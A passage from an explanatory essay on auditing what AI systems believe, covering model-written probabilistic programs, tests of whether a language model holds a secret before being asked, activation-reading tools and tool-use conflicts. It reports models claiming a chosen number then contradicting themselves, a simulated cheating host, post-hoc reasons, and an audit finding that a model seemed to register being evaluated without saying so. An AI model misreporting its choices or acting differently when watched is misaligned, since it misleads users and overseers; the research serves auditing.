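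Once the system has written a program, the probabilities that program defines are its implied beliefs, and an auditor can query them like those of any other probabilistic program. For the whole system, though, an answer from one program is a constructed answer, because another run could have written a different program. Before a run, the system fixes only the chance of each program. That chance depends on the language model's weights, the prompt and the sampling settings, so all three belong inside the boundary that the auditor records.

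### Two programs that disagree about Val

Programs written for different questions can define the same variable differently. In one of the tug-of-war programs from Wong and colleagues, effort doesn't depend on strength, but in one of their canoe programs, weak athletes are far more likely than strong ones to make little effort.

Suppose Val is a strong canoeist who has just lost a race. Someone asks the system whether Val held back, and it writes program A. Someone else asks whether Val will win the next race, and it writes program B, which also includes Val's effort in the lost race. Half of all athletes are strong, and in both programs a strong athlete loses 10% of races at full effort and 60% when holding back.

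| Probability of holding back | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| A strong athlete | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| A weak athlete | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| An athlete of unknown strength | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Val, after the loss | 0.60 | 0.24 |

In program A, the probability that Val holds back and loses is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, and the probability that Val makes full effort and loses is 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08. Given a loss, the probability that Val held back is therefore 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.08) = 0.60. In program B, the first two probabilities are 0.03 and 0.095, so the probability that Val held back, given a loss, is 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.095) = 0.24.

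Each program obeys the laws of probability, but the system as a whole doesn't. If it bets according to its current program, then while answering one question it will pay up to $60 for a ticket worth $100 if Val held back, and while answering the other it will sell the same ticket for as little as $24. It can lose $36 this way whatever Val did. Neither user would notice, because the person who asked about the next race never sees program B's figure for effort.

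### Repeating the synthesis

An auditor should save the translated code, all eight descriptions with their scores, the program and its output, and then put the same question to the system many more times. In *Large Language Bayes*, Domke (2025) asked a language model 1,024 times for a program that predicts whether it will rain the next day from a daily record of rain. He gave the model only a description of the problem, and then ran the 960 working programs on 22 days of records. Many treated the days as independent and gave a probability of rain near 0.364, the share of rainy days. Others gave about 0.667, the share of days whose weather matched the day before.

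The plain average of all the answers was 0.573. Domke prefers to weight each program by the probability it gave to the observed data:

P(answer | data, question) = the sum over programs *m* of P(*m* | data, question) × P(answer | data, *m*)

P(*m* | data, question) is proportional to the probability that the language model writes *m* times the probability that *m* assigns to the data. With these weights, the probability of rain rose to 0.793, almost entirely because of one program that tracked patterns over several days. If only one run in 960 produces such a program, an auditor who repeats the question ten times has about a 1% chance of seeing one.

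We can apply the same weighting to Val. If the language model writes programs A and B equally often, the plain average is 0.42. Program A gave Val's loss a probability of 0.20 and program B gave it 0.125, so A gets more weight and the average rises to 0.46. But a system that writes only one program will answer 0.60 if it writes A and 0.24 if it writes B. For such a system, the auditor should report the spread of answers and how often each occurs, and report an average only for systems that compute one.

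Repeating a run won't reveal a mistake that all the runs share. Wong and colleagues found that their programs were too similar and relied heavily on the examples in the prompt. The system often failed to represent an injury that affects only later matches until they gave it an example of how to handle the order of events. Before that, more runs would mostly have repeated the error. Weighting the programs doesn't help either. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) explains that weighting assumes at least one of the candidate programs is adequate. The two programs' weights still add up to 1 even if Val lost because of an injury that neither program includes.

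### Rewording the question

If the answer changes when a question is reworded to give the same information, the system's choice of model depends on something that shouldn't matter. A different answer can be justified if the new wording gives different information. Domke described a coin that had come up heads 14 times in 20 as fresh from the mint, apparently normal, or visibly bent. The estimates of its bias rightly differed, because each description gives different evidence about the coin.

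An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. When Wong and colleagues replaced the full explanation of each sport with the brief one, the programs' answers barely changed, while people's answers about canoe racing changed noticeably. The system may have kept to the same model because the examples in its prompt hadn't changed. An auditor who can edit the prompt should vary the examples as well as the question.

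It also helps to change the facts in a way that should move the answer in a known direction. Zhang and colleagues wrote eight versions of a story in which an athlete called Jamal looked steadily stronger, and checked that the estimates of his strength rose from one version to the next. This test detects a model that responds to evidence in the wrong direction, but not one that responds in the right direction by the wrong amount. Rewording also misses that error if it is the same under every wording.

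### Comparing shared variables

The auditor has to put the same query to programs written for different questions to find the disagreement about Val. One comparison may not be enough, because Programs A and B give identical answers about an athlete of unknown strength and differ only when the auditor adds that Val is strong. The comparison should cover several combinations of evidence, including unusual ones.

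Two models can use the same variable name for different quantities. Wong and colleagues show a tug-of-war program that defines a team's pull as the sum of its members' pulls, and a description for another program that defines it as the average. In matches between pairs, the only kind in their first two experiments, both definitions always give the same winner. But if two athletes who pull 50 each face one who pulls 80, the pair wins under the sum, 100 to 80, and loses under the average, 50 to 80. Comparing the models' predictions about matches is therefore safer than comparing their values for a variable called "team strength".

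This check cannot test a variable that appears in only one program. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same language model wrote both programs and may have made the same mistake twice. Zhang and colleagues compared their programs with those that Wong and colleagues had released for the same stories, and the answers agreed closely. That makes accidents in the code less likely, but both sets of programs came from similar prompting steps. Zhang and colleagues still call for human audits of program quality.

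### Adding a variable that the system left out

The auditor can also add a missing variable to the program and check whether the answer changes. Suppose we add injury to program A, with a 5% chance that Val was injured and a 90% chance that an injured athlete loses, regardless of effort. The probability that Val held back and lost becomes 0.20 × (0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.123. The probability that Val made full effort and lost becomes 0.80 × (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.112. Given the loss, the probability that Val held back falls from 0.60 to 0.52, and the probability that Val was injured is 0.19.

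The auditor should make this change in the program, not in the question. A question that mentions injury is likely to put injury into the next program, so the auditor can't use it to learn whether the system would have considered injury unprompted. But editing the program requires the auditor to choose the numbers. With a 1% chance of injury, the answer moves only to 0.58. The test shows how much leaving out injury could matter under stated assumptions, and the system may never have held a view about those assumptions.

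Thinking of the missing variables is harder. The seven descriptions that the language model wrote and rejected are a good place to start, since they may include causes that the final program lacks. Programs from repeated runs may include more. People can also suggest some, as 20 participants did when they gave Wong and colleagues 81 new facts about their tournaments. If the program lacks a cause and none of these sources includes it, the audit will miss it too.

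## Testing whether a language model had an answer before it was asked

When a language model answers a question directly instead of writing a program to answer it, the auditor has only the conversation to examine and no program to save and rerun. If someone asks the model to think of a number from 1 to 10 and keep it secret, it will usually reply that it has one in mind. A few messages later it may say the number was 7. The auditor wants to know whether 7 was a commitment, fixed before anyone asked what the number was, or a constructed answer that could as easily have been 4.

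Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, discuss the problem using twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. They argue that a language model in the first player's role never selects an object. It generates each answer to fit the earlier ones, and every object that fits them all remains possible. They propose testing this in a chat program that can regenerate the last reply. Suppose the guesser gives up, the model says the object was a teapot, and the guesser regenerates that reply. A player who had been thinking of a teapot would name it again, but the model will sometimes name something else, such as a doorbell, that also fits every earlier answer.

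The model behaves like the eye-colour program without memoization, except that its earlier answers limit what it can draw next. Shanahan and colleagues note that this is easy to fix by having the model record an object in a monologue hidden from the user, or in coded form in the visible conversation. Whether an assistant had an answer before it was asked therefore depends partly on where it could have recorded one.

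### Where an assistant could keep a secret

Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, examine each part of a deployed assistant. The model's weights are the same for every user and don't change during a conversation, so they can hold a general habit, such as favouring 7, but not a number chosen for one game. The transcript lasts from turn to turn because the software feeds the whole conversation back to the model each time. But the user can read the transcript, so writing the number there reveals it.

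The attention cache can't hold a hidden answer that the text and the model's weights don't determine, although it seems a more likely place for one. The cache stores lists of numbers that the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word) and uses when processing later tokens. Storing them avoids computing them again, but they depend only on the text and the weights. Chance enters only when the software picks the next token, which then becomes part of the text.

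Suppose 1,000 conversations open with the same request and the same reply, "Done, I've thought of one." The cache is identical in all of them, apart from small rounding differences, so it can't hold a 7 in some conversations and a 4 in others. It could still hold a 7 in every one.

Many models also write private reasoning before they reply, and a model could write its number there. Many systems discard this reasoning at the end of each turn, but according to Kocakir and Ugurdag, newer Claude models keep it by default, and OpenAI lets developers pass it back to the model. Retained reasoning helps only if the model writes the number down, and an auditor who can read the reasoning can check whether it did.

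If nothing retains the reasoning, either the weights and the text determine the number, so it is the same in every game with that text, or the model has no number until a question forces it to produce one.

### Adding up the yeses

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, devised a test that needs only the model's answers. They asked a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, supplied a reply saying it had done so, and then asked whether the number was 1. In separate conversations, they asked the same question about each number from 2 to 10, with 200 trials for every number.

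If the model chooses its number before the question and answers honestly, it says "yes" to 3 exactly when its number is 3. The probability of "yes" to 3 is then the probability that it chose 3. Since the model must have chosen one of the ten numbers, the ten probabilities have to add up to 1:

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

Huang and colleagues tested 17 models released in 2024 and 2025. For eleven of them the total was below 0.05, which means they answered "no" to almost every number. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models were judging how likely a guess was to be right. Any one guess out of ten is probably wrong, so "no" is the likelier answer. Of the other six, o3-mini had a total of 0.205, DeepSeek-R1 0.64, and the largest LLaMA 3.1 model 1.195.

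Two models had totals close to 1, with 0.98 for the smallest LLaMA 3.1 model and 1.085 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. With 200 trials per number, sampling error could explain both differences from 1. But a model that hasn't chosen a number can also have a total of 1, if it answers "yes" one time in ten whichever number it is asked about (10 × 0.1 = 1). A total of 1 is therefore very weak evidence that a model had already chosen a number, although a total far from 1 does show that it wasn't answering honestly about a number it had already chosen.

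Changing the range can reveal that a total near 1 was luck. When Huang and colleagues asked the same version of GPT-4o for a number from 1 to 3, its total was 2.18, so on average it said "yes" to more than two of the three possibilities. With a range of 1 to 20, the total was 0.08.

An auditor could instead ask about all ten numbers in a single conversation. A model that said "yes" at random one time in ten would give exactly one "yes" in only about 39% of conversations. But a language model can read its earlier answers, so once it has said "yes" to 4, it can say "no" to every other number, whether or not it had a number when the game began. So the auditor needs to ask about several possibilities without letting one answer influence the next.

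### Forking the conversation

Copying the conversation solves this problem. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had models play the host in Hangman, choosing a secret word and showing where each correctly guessed letter belongs. After four turns, the researchers made several copies of the conversation. They asked for the word in one copy, and in the others they asked whether it was a particular word. They tested five candidates that fitted the game so far, one of which was the word the model had revealed. The model passed if it said "yes" to the revealed word and "no" to the other four, and had not given the word away earlier.

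In another task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness, as it might for a medical student practising diagnosis. Baldelli and colleagues ran 50 games for each combination of task, model and method. They tested two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Qwen3, which are open-weight models from OpenAI and Alibaba. Each range below runs from the lowest to the highest pass rate:

| What the model could use | Hangman | Diagnosis |
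|---|---|---|
| The visible conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| The conversation plus a memory system that retrieves past information | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All its earlier private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Private notes, rewritten every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

A model can pass by luck. If it answers "yes" to each of the five candidates independently with probability *p*, it passes with probability *p*(1 − *p*)⁴, which peaks at about 8% when *p* is 0.2. The Hangman scores for models with only the conversation are therefore close to what random answers could produce. The diagnosis scores may be higher because the symptoms make one illness more likely than the rest, so that a model can reach the same diagnosis in every copy without having chosen it at the start.

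The models failed in different ways. The smaller GPT-OSS model usually answered "no" to every candidate, including the one it had just revealed. The larger one often did the same when playing the patient in the diagnosis task, but in Hangman it tended to answer "yes" to several words. Qwen3 32B's low scores in the diagnosis task, the 16% and 18% in the table, came largely from naming the illness during the conversation, so a private place to write doesn't help if the model then tells the user what it wrote.

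The notes were usually under 100 tokens, about a tenth as long as the retained reasoning. They worked best when the software made the model update them on every turn. Leaving the timing of updates to the model worked less well, and Qwen3 32B passed only 12% of Hangman games that way.

### What the impossibility theorem excludes

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that training can't remove the problem for any agent whose replies depend only on the visible conversation. By their theorem, such an agent can't guarantee both that the conversation leaves the secret open until the rules of the game settle it and that every reply is correct for one fixed secret.

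The proof starts from a point in the game where two secrets still fit. In Hangman, the visible pattern might be "_azz", which fits both "jazz" and "razz". Suppose the user guesses J. If the secret is "jazz", the agent must fill in the first letter, and if it is "razz", the agent must say there is no J. But the conversation so far is the same in both cases, so the probability that the agent gives a particular reply doesn't depend on the secret. It therefore can't be certain to answer correctly in both cases.

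However, an agent that always chooses "jazz" satisfies both conditions. Its replies depend only on the visible conversation and its own fixed habit, and they are always correct for "jazz". A user who sees "_azz" still can't rule out "razz". The proof doesn't apply to this agent because the proof compares two cases, and the case in which the secret is "razz" never occurs.

The secret can vary from game to game. Suppose a model's secret is always the last digit of the number of letters in the user's opening message. "Think of a digit" has 13 letters, so the secret is 3, and "Please think of a digit" has 19, so the secret is 9. The model needn't count the letters until a question requires it, but the opening message already settles all its answers. An auditor who knew the rule could work them out in advance, just as someone with a copy of LazyPPL's stored seed could work out Bob's eye colour.

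The theorem excludes only a freely chosen secret, one that could differ between two games with identical visible text. Kocakir and Ugurdag's version, for a number game, also excludes only such secrets. Their exclusion is a serious restriction for a game or a teaching exercise, since students would soon learn that the simulated patient always has the flu. It matters much less to an auditor who wants to know what a model believes. A belief about the capital of France isn't supposed to vary at random between identical conversations, so the theorem gives no reason to doubt that a model can have that belief before anyone asks.

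In experiments by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o had something close to a habitual secret. They reran the August 2024 version of the model at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at 0 the software always picks the most probable one. At 0.1, the model said "yes" to 7 in 89.5% of trials, "yes" to 6 in 8.5%, and almost never to any other number. The rates for all the numbers add up to 0.985. The model came fairly close to being committed to 7, but it favored 7 from game to game, so anyone who played twice could guess the secret.

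### When the answers stop fitting

An ordinary user can't fork a conversation, and usually first notices a problem when a contradiction appears. Kocakir and Ugurdag measured when contradictions appear in Bulls and Cows, a game in which the host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digit. After each guess, the host says how many correct digits are in the right place and how many are in the wrong place. For example, if the number is 12345, the guess 12385 has four correct digits in the right place, while 45987 has two in the wrong place.

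There are 27,216 possible numbers, few enough for a computer to list all those that fit the host's answers. If no number fits, the host has contradicted itself. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a player who always guesses at random from the numbers that still fit. When the host has a real secret, the median count of remaining numbers falls to 3,864 after one answer, 542 after two, about 54 after three, 5 after four, and 1 by the fifth turn.

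A host that has no secret and ignores its earlier answers can avoid contradicting itself in the first turns, while many answers are still possible. In the simulation, this host had contradicted itself in 12% of games after two turns, 52% after four, 79% after five, and all games by the seventh. A host that took its earlier answers into account on 95% of turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games.

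On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games in Turkish against ChatGPT Voice, OpenAI's spoken assistant. A web page read out guesses chosen in the same way as in the simulation. In all five games the assistant said it had picked a number but then contradicted itself, first at turns 4, 5, 5, 7 and 6. Until then, its answers narrowed the possibilities about as fast as an honest host's would.

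In the fourth game, the assistant's first six answers ruled out every number except 73685. When the page guessed 73685, the assistant said that two digits were in the right place. At the end of four of the five games, it named a number that conflicted with most of its answers, and in the other game it said it had forgotten the number.

These contradictions don't prove that the host had no number, because a host with a number can also contradict itself by scoring guesses incorrectly. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other things, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. The model avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5% of 200 games. This rose to 21% when the researchers told it which object to use at every step, and to 27.5% when they also gave it the correct order of the objects by weight, size and so on.

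Huang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is holding an object in mind. But even when the object was written in the model's context, nearly three-quarters of the games ended in contradiction, so something else must cause much of the difficulty.

An auditor should therefore play the same game with a number placed in the model's hidden instructions, and compare how soon contradictions appear in the two games. Kocakir and Ugurdag didn't run this control. Their strongest reason for thinking that ChatGPT Voice had no number is that it seems to have had nowhere to keep one. That is uncertain, because OpenAI doesn't document whether the voice product retains reasoning between turns.

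### Honest hosts, lucky hosts and cheats

A host may give consistent answers without having chosen a secret. Suppose the secret is a number from 1 to 4, and the player asks whether it is above 2 and then whether it is 4. If the host chose a number at random before the game and answers honestly, the probability of "yes" to both questions is 1/4.

Another host draws a number only when a question arrives, answers truthfully about it, and throws it away. For the next question, it draws from the numbers consistent with its earlier answers. It says "yes" to the first question with probability 1/2. If it does, it draws from 3 and 4 for the second question and says "yes" again with probability 1/2. The probability of two yeses is again 1/4, and every other sequence of answers also has the same probability under both hosts.

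In the simulations of Bulls and Cows, beating either host took an average of 5.92 guesses. A player can't tell the hosts apart by their answers, for the same reason that a user can't find out by asking questions whether a memoized program drew Bob's eye colour at the start or on request.

A host without a secret can also cheat. A player who guesses the numbers from 1 to 10 in order needs 5.5 guesses on average against an honest host who chose at random. A cheating host can say "no" nine times and then claim the number was 10, without contradicting itself. In Bulls and Cows, Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a cheat that always gave the answer that left the most possible numbers. This lengthened the average game to 8.37 guesses, and only 2 of the 300 games ended before the eighth guess. A long game might make a player suspicious, but games with an honest host are sometimes long too.

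A record made before the first guess can expose this cheat even when the answers are consistent. Kocakir and Ugurdag propose that a server outside the language model draw the number and a long random string called a salt. The server runs both through a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. During the game, ordinary code scores the guesses. At the end, the server reveals the number and the salt, and the player recomputes the fingerprint to check that it matches.

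The player can't work backwards from the fingerprint to the number. If there were no salt, they could compute the fingerprints of all 27,216 numbers and find the match. The host can't change the number either, because nobody knows a practical way to find a different number and salt with the same full fingerprint. Kocakir and Ugurdag suggest that a voice assistant read out only the first few characters and show the rest on a screen. The player should check the rest, because eight characters have only about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for a dishonest host to search for a different number and salt that match.

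A matching fingerprint proves that the number was fixed before the game. The player can then check every score against that number. But the commitment is in the server's records, so it belongs to the assistant as a whole. If the auditor defines the system as the language model alone, that system still has no secret and only passes on scores.

A simpler method is to put the number in the model's hidden instructions. This fixes the number, but the model may score guesses wrongly or reveal the number when asked, and the player cannot check that it was there from the start.

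### Deferred commitment

The usual way to find out what a model chose is to ask it afterwards. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating the later answer as evidence of an earlier choice. The question adds text that changes the state from which the model answers, so the answer shows what the model favours after reading the question and may show nothing about what it had chosen before.

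Shkolnikov describes a test that removes the ambiguity. The auditor runs the same game many times at temperature 0, so that every reply is identical up to the final question, then raises the temperature for the answer alone. If the answer is 7 in one run and 3 in another, the difference arose during the last reply, because everything before it, including any hidden reasoning, was the same in every run. If that reasoning had contained a number that was still available to the model, almost all the answers would have agreed.

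Shkolnikov ran guessing games on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He gave each model a list of ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". He wrote the "DONE" into the conversation himself, so every run had the same text. When he asked which option the model had chosen, its answers were spread across the ten.

Both models could reliably use a secret choice when it was written in the text. In a comparison condition, the hidden instructions named option 8 as the secret choice, and the models gave that option about 99.9% of the answer probability. When asked for the value listed under it, both models answered correctly in all 160 cases.

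Because the weights are public, Shkolnikov could read the probability of each answer directly instead of collecting thousands of samples. An auditor who does this may find, for example, that 7 has a probability of 0.95. A reply of "7" is still a constructed answer, since one reply in twenty would be something else. The auditor should also try several wordings of the final question. If one wording favours 7 and another favours 3, the preference depends on the wording, and the model wasn't committed to either number.

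The test also changes how we should read some earlier results. Yifan Luo and colleagues stopped guessing games at different points, asked each time what the model had chosen, and found that the answer drifted. They concluded that the model's internal belief about its secret was changing. But Shkolnikov found a similar drift when there was no secret, and almost none when the hidden instructions contained one. The drift that Luo and colleagues saw could therefore have occurred because the model had never formed a belief about a secret.

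A model can also produce its reasons for a choice after the choice has been made. When Shkolnikov let the model pick an option at random and left that choice in the conversation, its later answers matched the choice about 99% of the time, and it gave reasons for them. Those reasons couldn't have caused the original choice, because it was random.

A number trick used by Huang and colleagues shows how convincing an answer can be even when a model chooses it only after being asked. They asked a model to think of four numbers, duplicate the list, set one number aside, and then shuffle and discard the rest by a fixed routine. Whichever numbers the model starts with, the last one left must equal the one it set aside. Models answering without written reasoning succeeded in at most 26% of trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons privately before it replies, succeeded in all 150.

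DeepSeek-R1 could pass without choosing any numbers at the start. It could pick four numbers when the last question arrived, run through the whole routine in its private reasoning, and report a consistent result. A model could also pass by answering "7" to both parts of the question without doing the routine, and 7 appeared in about two-thirds of the correct answers from two of OpenAI's reasoning models.

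### Answers that settle before they appear

In the guessing game, only habit favours one number over another. For most questions put to a language model, the text and the model's weights together point to an answer. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how early a model settles on such an answer. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and told it to write several lines of working before its final answer.

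At each token, before the verdict appeared, they calculated how probable the model would find each verdict if it came next. They then took the logarithm of the ratio:

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

They counted the preference as settled at the first token where δ was at least 2 in favour of the eventual answer, provided the preference never switched before the answer appeared. A δ of 2 means "yes" is about 7.4 times as probable as "no", or 88% against 12%.

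In the four main versions of the task, the preference settled an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared. In the basic version, the answer appeared after about 43 tokens, and the preference had settled 17 tokens earlier. In a stricter version of the experiment, the preference settled fewer tokens before the answer. In one task, the model got 84% of the answers right, but its last preference before the verdict always matched the answer it gave. In eight of the cases where it was wrong, its preference had settled on the wrong answer an average of about 19 tokens before that answer appeared.

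These results don't conflict with Shkolnikov's. The four numbers in the prompt determine whether their sum is even, so the model has something to work out, and its preference can settle once it has made enough progress. When a model is told to pick a number in secret, it has nothing to work out.

A settled preference still isn't quite a commitment, because a model that gives its preferred answer a probability of 88% and samples at a temperature of 1 would give the other answer about one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by always taking the most probable token, but the prompt then determines the entire reply, so the 17 to 31 tokens measure only when the answer becomes visible as a preference. The measurement also requires the finished reply, since nobody can know that a preference will never switch until the answer has appeared.

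The model may therefore do some of its working after it has settled on an answer, but that working may still be useful. When the researchers altered the model's internal state to push δ towards the other answer, the final answer rarely changed. An auditor can use a settled preference to predict the reply, but the preference may not cause it.

### Translating activations into text

δ requires the auditor to know the possible answers in advance. Other tools try to read an answer, or anything else, from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The test question said that the car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash the car. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be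 there, but Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs.

Jo gave the oracle the model's activations from just before the recommendation appeared and asked whether the model was going to say "walk" or "drive". The oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%). On activations from unrelated prompts, it answered "walk" only 17% of the time, so it was detecting something about the car-wash question.

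Six of the 22 runs ended with the correct answer, "drive", but the oracle had answered "walk" for five of those six. Jo suggests that "walk" is the model's default answer and that long reasoning sometimes overrides it. This explanation is tentative because there were only six such runs, but it means an auditor who reads "walk" from the activations may have found a default that later reasoning overrides.

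The wording of the question strongly affected the oracle's accuracy. Jo also gave the oracle activations from runs in which the model had just written its recommendation to walk, so these contained the answer. When asked "What answer is this model going to give?", the oracle was right in only 2 of 16 cases. When asked to choose between walking and driving, it was right in 11. An auditor who had tried only the open question might have concluded that the activations held no answer. Auditors therefore need to test each wording on activations whose content they already know.

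Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations without needing a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

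Researchers at Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model seemed to register that it was being evaluated without saying so, and they supported these findings with independent methods. The independent support matters because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the two copies could in principle learn wording that helps with the rebuilding but misleads a human reader.

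A simpler tool applies one fixed calculation at each layer of the network and produces a list of words for the concepts represented there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards noisy data when fitting the calculation and filters out spurious words. This version more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting the reasoning into words. Such a model may also be better able to derive a secret from the opening prompt and keep to it without leaving any trace in the text. Lindsey says concern about unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that read activations directly.

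Even a perfectly reliable tool could read only what the model has computed from the text so far. An auditor looking for a secret number should read the activations after the model says it has chosen and before anyone asks what it chose, because the question may produce the answer. If the tool finds a 7, the auditor can ask for the number in several copies of the conversation and check whether the answers are also 7. They can also change the activations and check whether the answers change with them, which is Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use. If all three results point to 7, the model had a number before it was asked, but it will have the same number in every game that opens with the same text.

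The same limit applies to ordinary beliefs. If nothing in the conversation has led the model to multiply 4,817 by 36, its activations need not contain the product, even if its weights would lead it to answer 173,412 every time someone asked. Finding no answer in the activations shows only that the model hasn't computed one yet, and the auditor still has to ask the model to find out what it would compute.

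## Auditing a language model that calls tools

A language model with a calculator can answer 4,817 × 36 from its weights or by calling the tool, and it usually chooses which. An auditor therefore has to find out where an answer came from before reporting it as something the model represents as true. Tools can also return different results at different times, and calling some of them changes things outside the model.

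### One pass through the loop

A user might ask an assistant how many dollars 100 euros is worth. The model's input contains the question and a description of each available tool, including its name, purpose and the arguments it takes. The model generates either an answer or a tool call, such as a request to an exchange-rate tool with the arguments "EUR" and "USD". If it generates a call, ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result, 1.10, to the model's input. The model continues from the longer input and may call another tool or answer "110 dollars".

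Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH*, write the loop as a sequence of draws from the model's probability distribution:

- The first output comes from P(output | question, tool descriptions).
- After a call, the next output comes from P(output | question, tool descriptions, call, reply).

The tool itself appears in neither line. The model has only a description of the tool and whatever reply comes back.

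The basic pattern dates from ReAct (2022), which had models alternate between written reasoning and actions, and Toolformer (2023), which trained a model to use tools through self-supervised learning. Agents still use the reason-and-act loop, but much more software now surrounds it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls this software the harness, meaning all the code that runs between one model call and the next. The harness runs the tools, formats their output, shortens the conversation when it gets too long, and reads and writes saved memory. The text that reaches the model may therefore differ from what the tool returned.

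### Conflicts between tool and memory

The weights determine what the model would say about the exchange rate without the tool, and the tool supplies the current rate. The final answer also depends on the model's policy, meaning its tendency to call the tool and to accept the reply. The policy is also in the weights, although the prompt influences it. An auditor usually has to infer the policy from experiments.

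Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, asked models each question twice, telling them once to use only their memory and once to use only tools. They discarded responses that didn't follow the instruction. The questions came from standard tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Four of the seven models show how much the results varied, as percentages of all questions:

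| Model | Answers conflict | Only the tool-based answer is right | Only the memory-based answer is right | Both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 7.2% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 9.1% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 26.9% | 8.3% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4% | 5.6% | 33.4% | 36.4% |

When the answer from memory and the answer from the tool conflicted, GPT-4o was more often right with the tool and QwQ was more often right from memory. A tool-based answer can be wrong even when the tool works, because the model may choose the wrong tool, pass it the wrong arguments or misread its output. Some of the conflicts may also be ordinary variation, since a model can give two different answers from memory alone. An auditor who repeats this test on a current model should ask the memory-only question several times to measure that variation, then subtract it from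 the rate of conflicts.

### Replies that overwrite correct answers

A tool's reply can correct a model that was wrong or mislead one that was right. In *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models on four sets of difficult questions, with and without access to Python and Wikipedia. They measured the probability each model gave to the possible answers before and after it used the tools.

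They describe the change with a formula for log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*):

log-odds after = (1 − λ) × log-odds before + λ × log-odds supported by the tool

The weight λ runs from 0, where the tool has no effect, to 1, where the tool's result fully replaces the model's initial estimate. Suppose the tool's evidence supports a probability of 0.6 for the right answer, and the model sets λ to 0.5. An initial probability of 0.30 then rises to 0.44, but one of 0.95 falls to 0.84. Zhao and colleagues prove that, by a standard measure of error, the best weight is zero whenever the model's initial log-odds for the right answer are at least as high as the tool's average.

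The results for their main model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, follow this pattern. In 70,591 comparisons, the tool's estimated support for the right answer was at least as strong as the model's own, and the right answer gained 23 percentage points on average. The model went from right to wrong in 0.5% of these cases. In the other 13,756 comparisons, the model's own support was stronger, and the right answer lost 11 percentage points on average. The model went from right to wrong in 15.2% of these cases.

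Some of this harm would happen by chance, because a high starting probability has more room to drop. To estimate how much, the researchers kept each starting probability and shuffled the changes among the questions. In the second group, the right answer's probability had fallen from above one half to below it in 15.3% of cases. After shuffling, this happened in 6.1% of cases, or 10.2% when changes were shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty from the same test. The 10.2% figure suggests that chance and difficulty could account for about two-thirds of these reversals.

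One question asked how many ways there are to choose 82 items from 85. The correct option was that both 98,770 and the equivalent expression C(85,3) were right, and the model gave it a probability of 0.99. After Python confirmed that the two were equal, the model switched to an option containing only the number, again with a probability of 0.99. Its initial answer and the tool's output were both correct, so the mistake came from how the model combined them.

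The way a prompt presents a clue also affects how much weight the model gives it. Zhao and colleagues took misleading clues from cases in which tool use had overturned a correct answer, and showed them to the models again with tools switched off. On average, the clue overturned the correct answer in 50% of cases when the prompt presented it as a tool's output, and in 19% when the prompt also limited the tool's authority. The clue was the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the prompt. The rates don't measure how common the error is, because the researchers chose clues that had already misled the models.

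The model's confidence is little help in finding such errors. Of the wrong tool-assisted answers whose evidence was irrelevant or contradicted them, 98.2% had a probability of at least 0.8.

### Calls the model did not need

A tool call doesn't show that the model lacked the answer. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, gave models each school arithmetic problem eight times without tools and counted a problem as simple if the model got it right at least half the time. They then let the model decide whether to use tools.

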